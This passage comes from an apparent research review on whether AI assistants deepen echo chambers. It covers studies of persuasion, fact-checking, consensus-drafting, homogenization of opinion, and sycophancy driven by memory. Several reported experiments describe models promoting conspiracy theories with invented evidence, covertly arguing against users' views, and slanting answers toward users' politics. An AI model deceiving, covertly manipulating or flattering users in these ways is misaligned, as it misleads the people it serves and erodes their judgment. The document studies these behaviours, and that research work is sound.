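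Newer models differed sharply when they were told to promote a theory and were free to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. So the advantage of truth seems to depend on the choices each developer makes.

The truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, after the AI corrected its false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory also fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 after any model argued for it. An assistant that misleads people may therefore spread less misinformation to their friends than its effect on belief suggests, although the posts were hypothetical.

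### Checking claims and finding common ground

Fact-checking is closer to ordinary use, because people choose to ask. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity in 2025. The two assistants agreed in most cases and rarely disagreed strongly. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, though that result may not apply to the version that answers on X. The study also found that the answers moved users toward the assistants' conclusions, which improves users' judgment only when those conclusions are right.

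Fact checks may also seem most credible to the people who need them least. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults check claims about the climate with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found the information more credible. But people who distrust a source can still be persuaded by it. When Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, people with low trust in AI lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by about 11 points more than the control group.

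A chatbot can also draw people together by writing a shared statement from their separate opinions. Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms of it, which the system uses to draft and select a revised statement in the same way.

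Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' own views often moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

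This supports the hope of Gabriel and colleagues that assistants might reveal common ground. But the machine works because it has everyone's opinions, including those a member would rather not hear, while a private assistant normally has only one person's. The machine also does not check facts, so a group could agree on something untrue.

### The fear of a shared opinion

Some people accept that assistants will bring opinion together but worry about homogenization, a narrowing of the range of opinion because many people rely on similar answers. This could make each person better informed and still leave the public as a whole worse at finding its mistakes.

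Suppose five people check a claim with five independent sources, each right 80 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 94 percent of the time, because separate errors tend to cancel out. If all five ask the same assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time, each person does better than before, but all five are wrong together in the remaining 10 percent of cases, and nobody has a reason to object. Real sources are rarely independent, least of all on social media, where people repost one another's mistakes, so the actual drop in the majority's accuracy would probably be smaller than the one here, from 94 to 90 percent.

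Good evidence shows that many people now ask the same few assistants. The Argument puts ChatGPT's audience at about 900 million people a week, and notes that the leading companies share much of their training data and hire from the same small pool of researchers. According to the article, the assistants' errors will probably lean toward mainstream opinion, which makes them harder to spot than a conspiracy theory. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek the same 15 questions in several languages, in a test the article describes. The models tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. People who share those values may welcome this, but it means an assistant can bring one culture's assumptions into another, as Kirk and colleagues feared.

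These findings concern what assistants say and do not show that the public's opinions have narrowed. Users can also ask for the best case for almost any position. The Argument replies that a few companies would still control the system that writes all those cases, much as a few publishers might print books that disagree with one another. Vox points out that an authoritarian government could exploit that control. Honest mistakes by experts could also become harder to find and correct.

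Television offers a precedent for the milder danger. In 1961 CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews, who tells the story, says the same remarks would have been perfectly acceptable a few years later. The networks' shared view changed only after opinion outside them had changed.

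Assistants may also weaken the outside sources that could correct them. A Pew study of browsing in March 2025 found that people were about half as likely to click a link when Google showed an AI summary above its results. The Argument also cites a later study, from January and February 2026, in which these summaries cut clicks to other sites by 38 percent. News organizations lose income when readers stop visiting, and Vox expects them to produce less of the timely, verified reporting that assistants' answers depend on.

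## What ordinary use does to answers and beliefs

In most of the experiments behind these two cases, researchers told a chatbot to flatter, argue or mislead. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, but it may remember its user. Its effect on echo chambers depends on how much memory biases its answers, whether agreeable answers harden people's views, whether personal data makes persuasion stronger, and how much people rely on it.

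### Memory and the slant of answers

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full chat history or a short memory profile based on it, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault on the writer's part.

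Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sycophantic answer 30 percent of the time. A memory profile raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, which started at 73 percent. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. For the three models affected by profiles, the full chat history had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the user made some models more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

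For political answers, Jain and colleagues measured perspective sycophancy, which means framing information from the user's point of view without openly endorsing it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a possible government policy on topics such as abortion and taxes, with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated how closely each answer matched their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its answers came a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 percent of the students reasonably accurately, and Claude 45 percent. Many people's chats may reveal too little for a model to slant its answers this way. However, the team did not test memory profiles on political questions, and profiles had a larger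 effect than chat history on advice.

Memory can also preserve a user's mistake and lose the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a plausible misconception to an assistant. They then asked models a question on the same subject, giving them either the whole chat or snippets extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on 5.7 percent of moral questions when given the whole chat, and on 18 to 41 percent when given snippets, depending on the memory system. On science questions the rate stayed below 4 percent.

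The snippets tended to record what the user had claimed and omit the assistant's reply. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate with one system, Mem0, fell from 42 to 7 percent on moral questions. When the user had been right, memory led models that had first answered a moral question wrongly to switch to the correct answer at least 72 percent of the time. Memory seems to strengthen whatever the user believed, although real users may express their beliefs less neatly than simulated ones.

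An assistant can tilt its answers without knowing any of the user's opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. They told the model the user's opinion, the user's political group, both or neither. Some models responded more to the opinion and others more to the group. A model that relies on the group can only guess the user's opinions, so a conservative with atypical views might get answers that lean toward opinions she doesn't hold. The assistant's role matters too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalized models deferred too much to users' beliefs in supportive or peer-like roles.

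The best evidence about a real product comes from Princeton University, in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the November midterms, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times in the person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing which ones had used memory. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

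memory effect = gap between answers in different settings − gap between answers in the same setting

The effect was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, answers to Democrats and Republicans ended up about 0.2 SD further apart. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly differed. Some individual shifts were much larger. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

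The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. The results also describe answers, not beliefs, so the 0.10 SD figure can't be compared with the 0.12 SD shift in opinion that X's feed produced. The audit may understate personalization as a whole, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

### When agreeable advice moderates its user

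A slanted answer does not always move its reader in the direction of the slant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided, either without help or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

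The chatbot was sycophantic: 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people's choices closer together. Those leaning toward a higher choice (giving more, for example) ended up 0.113 SD lower than similar people who had no conversation, and those leaning toward a lower one ended up 0.103 SD higher:

change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 SD

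Without a conversation, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations, so the chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. The result is probably not unique to this chatbot, because all 54 other models the team tested also favored the user's side, most of them less strongly.

Suppose, for example, that a user already knows four of the five arguments for her side and one of the five against it. If a chatbot randomly picks three of the arguments for her side and two of those against it, she will hear on average 0.6 new arguments in favor and 1.6 new ones against. If it picks four in favor and one against, she will hear on average 0.8 new arguments on each side, and has no reason to change her view.

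Conlon and Schwardmann saw much the same when they told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77 percent, and the gap was no longer significantly different from the gap without a conversation. So sycophancy influenced people, but at its usual level the new information outweighed it. The ordinary chatbot also made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer. They became more confident in their final choices, though not in the side they had first leaned toward.

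Few of these decisions had anything to do with party politics. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 was told to strengthen or weaken people's views on political issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they increased it. Sevi and Mekik describe what appears to be the same experiment in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More Than It Reinforces It*. They put the average loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points, but say only that GPT-4 weakened views "more reliably" than it strengthened them, which is consistent with some strengthening.

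People may argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, which could make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a person, because they thought an AI could not change its mind. The model also persuaded them more.

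Differences between the studies may explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Rathje and colleagues. In Rathje and colleagues' study, only the flattering chatbot made people significantly more extreme, and it did so through one-sided facts, whereas almost a quarter of the considerations in Conlon and Schwardmann's most sycophantic conversations still opposed the user. The studies also covered different topics. People with firm views on gun control have probably heard the other side's arguments, so a chatbot has less to teach them, and they may care more about being right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on questions tied to a person's identity.

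Sevi and Mekik's result is harder to reconcile with Rathje's, because their topics were political and one version of their chatbot had instructions to reinforce people's views. Participants who were already confident may have had little room to become more so. The experiment may also have been too small to reliably detect an increase of 3 or 4 points, roughly what Rathje and colleagues found.

The results of Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle fit the idea that omitted information matters most, since ordinary GPT-5.1 showed people little that could correct their guesses. An assistant that mentions even a few good objections may moderate its user's views, while an equally friendly one that mentions none may not.

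### Personal data and persuasion

An assistant with a lot of information about its user might change her mind more easily. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all of them changed people's attitudes. But neither microtargeted messages, which are fitted to personal data about the recipient, nor conversations with the AI were much more persuasive than a single generic message. Persuasion also moderated some people's opinions without reliably making them more willing to treat their opponents fairly.

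Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did find an advantage for conversation. In their experiments on British political issues, talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent (about 3 percentage points) more persuasive than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 percent (about 3.6 points). Because these gains are only a few percentage points, the disagreement with Argyle and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

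Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from how much information it can supply, and supplying it requires no personal data. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when these experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. After coaching, the experts could match the AI only when it was limited to human speed and message length.

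These systems had instructions to persuade, and an assistant that only answers questions may have much less influence. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model was clearly persuasive when instructed to argue for one side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect on people's positions.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot and also had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The third used only the unmodified chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for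 the open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The covert effect was less than a third of the 0.12 SD shift from seven weeks of X's feed, although this experiment covered only one policy. The open conversation had three times the effect of the feed. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month, close to the figure for X.

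However, the covert chatbot only argued against people's views, so the experiment did not directly test whether assistants deepen echo chambers by agreeing with users. Users may accept support more readily than opposition, and they may return more often to topics on which their assistant agrees with them. But an assistant can confirm views only on topics that come up, so it is unlikely to reinforce the immigration views of someone who asks it only for recipes.

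Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. But a lack of successful campaigns is weak evidence about whether assistants make people surer of what they already believe, because that effect would change few votes and nobody would need to organize it.

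### How much people rely on assistants

Estimates of how many people use AI for politics vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two surveys. In a Pew survey published in June 2026, 8 percent of American adults had used AI for election information. A survey from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the figure at 40 percent. The project attributes the difference to how the question was asked. Either figure may leave out people who only read the AI summaries in search results, which 65 percent of Americans say they see at least sometimes. If the lower figure is right, political echo chambers would be a problem for a small minority of users, at least for now.

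Using an assistant is different from epistemic dependence, which means relying on its judgment so much that one stops checking it or reasoning for oneself. It is also different from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool and may be harmless if the person can still check the result. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people stated a belief before and after reading an AI's response. In 21.0 percent of cases they switched to the AI's side, in 28.7 percent the AI agreed with them and they held their belief more strongly, and in 22.1 percent nothing changed.

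People thus followed the AI in about half the cases, sometimes toward their original view and sometimes away from it. This shows influence but not necessarily dependence, since a person who changes her mind after a sound fact check has reasoned well. The participants in Tomaino's studies who saw no point in arguing back came closer to dependence, because they gave up one way of testing what the AI told them. But they were discussing matters of taste, so they had little to lose by deferring to the AI.

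In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants wanted the chatbot more for complex problems and questions with a correct answer, and less for moral decisions. Those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than those who used it less often. This is evidence against the fear that heavy users are the easiest to push toward extremes, although heavy users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI. The experiment took only about an hour, whereas a habit of not checking the assistant's answers would develop over months or years. Researchers would have to take the assistant away and test how well its users reason alone to detect that habit.
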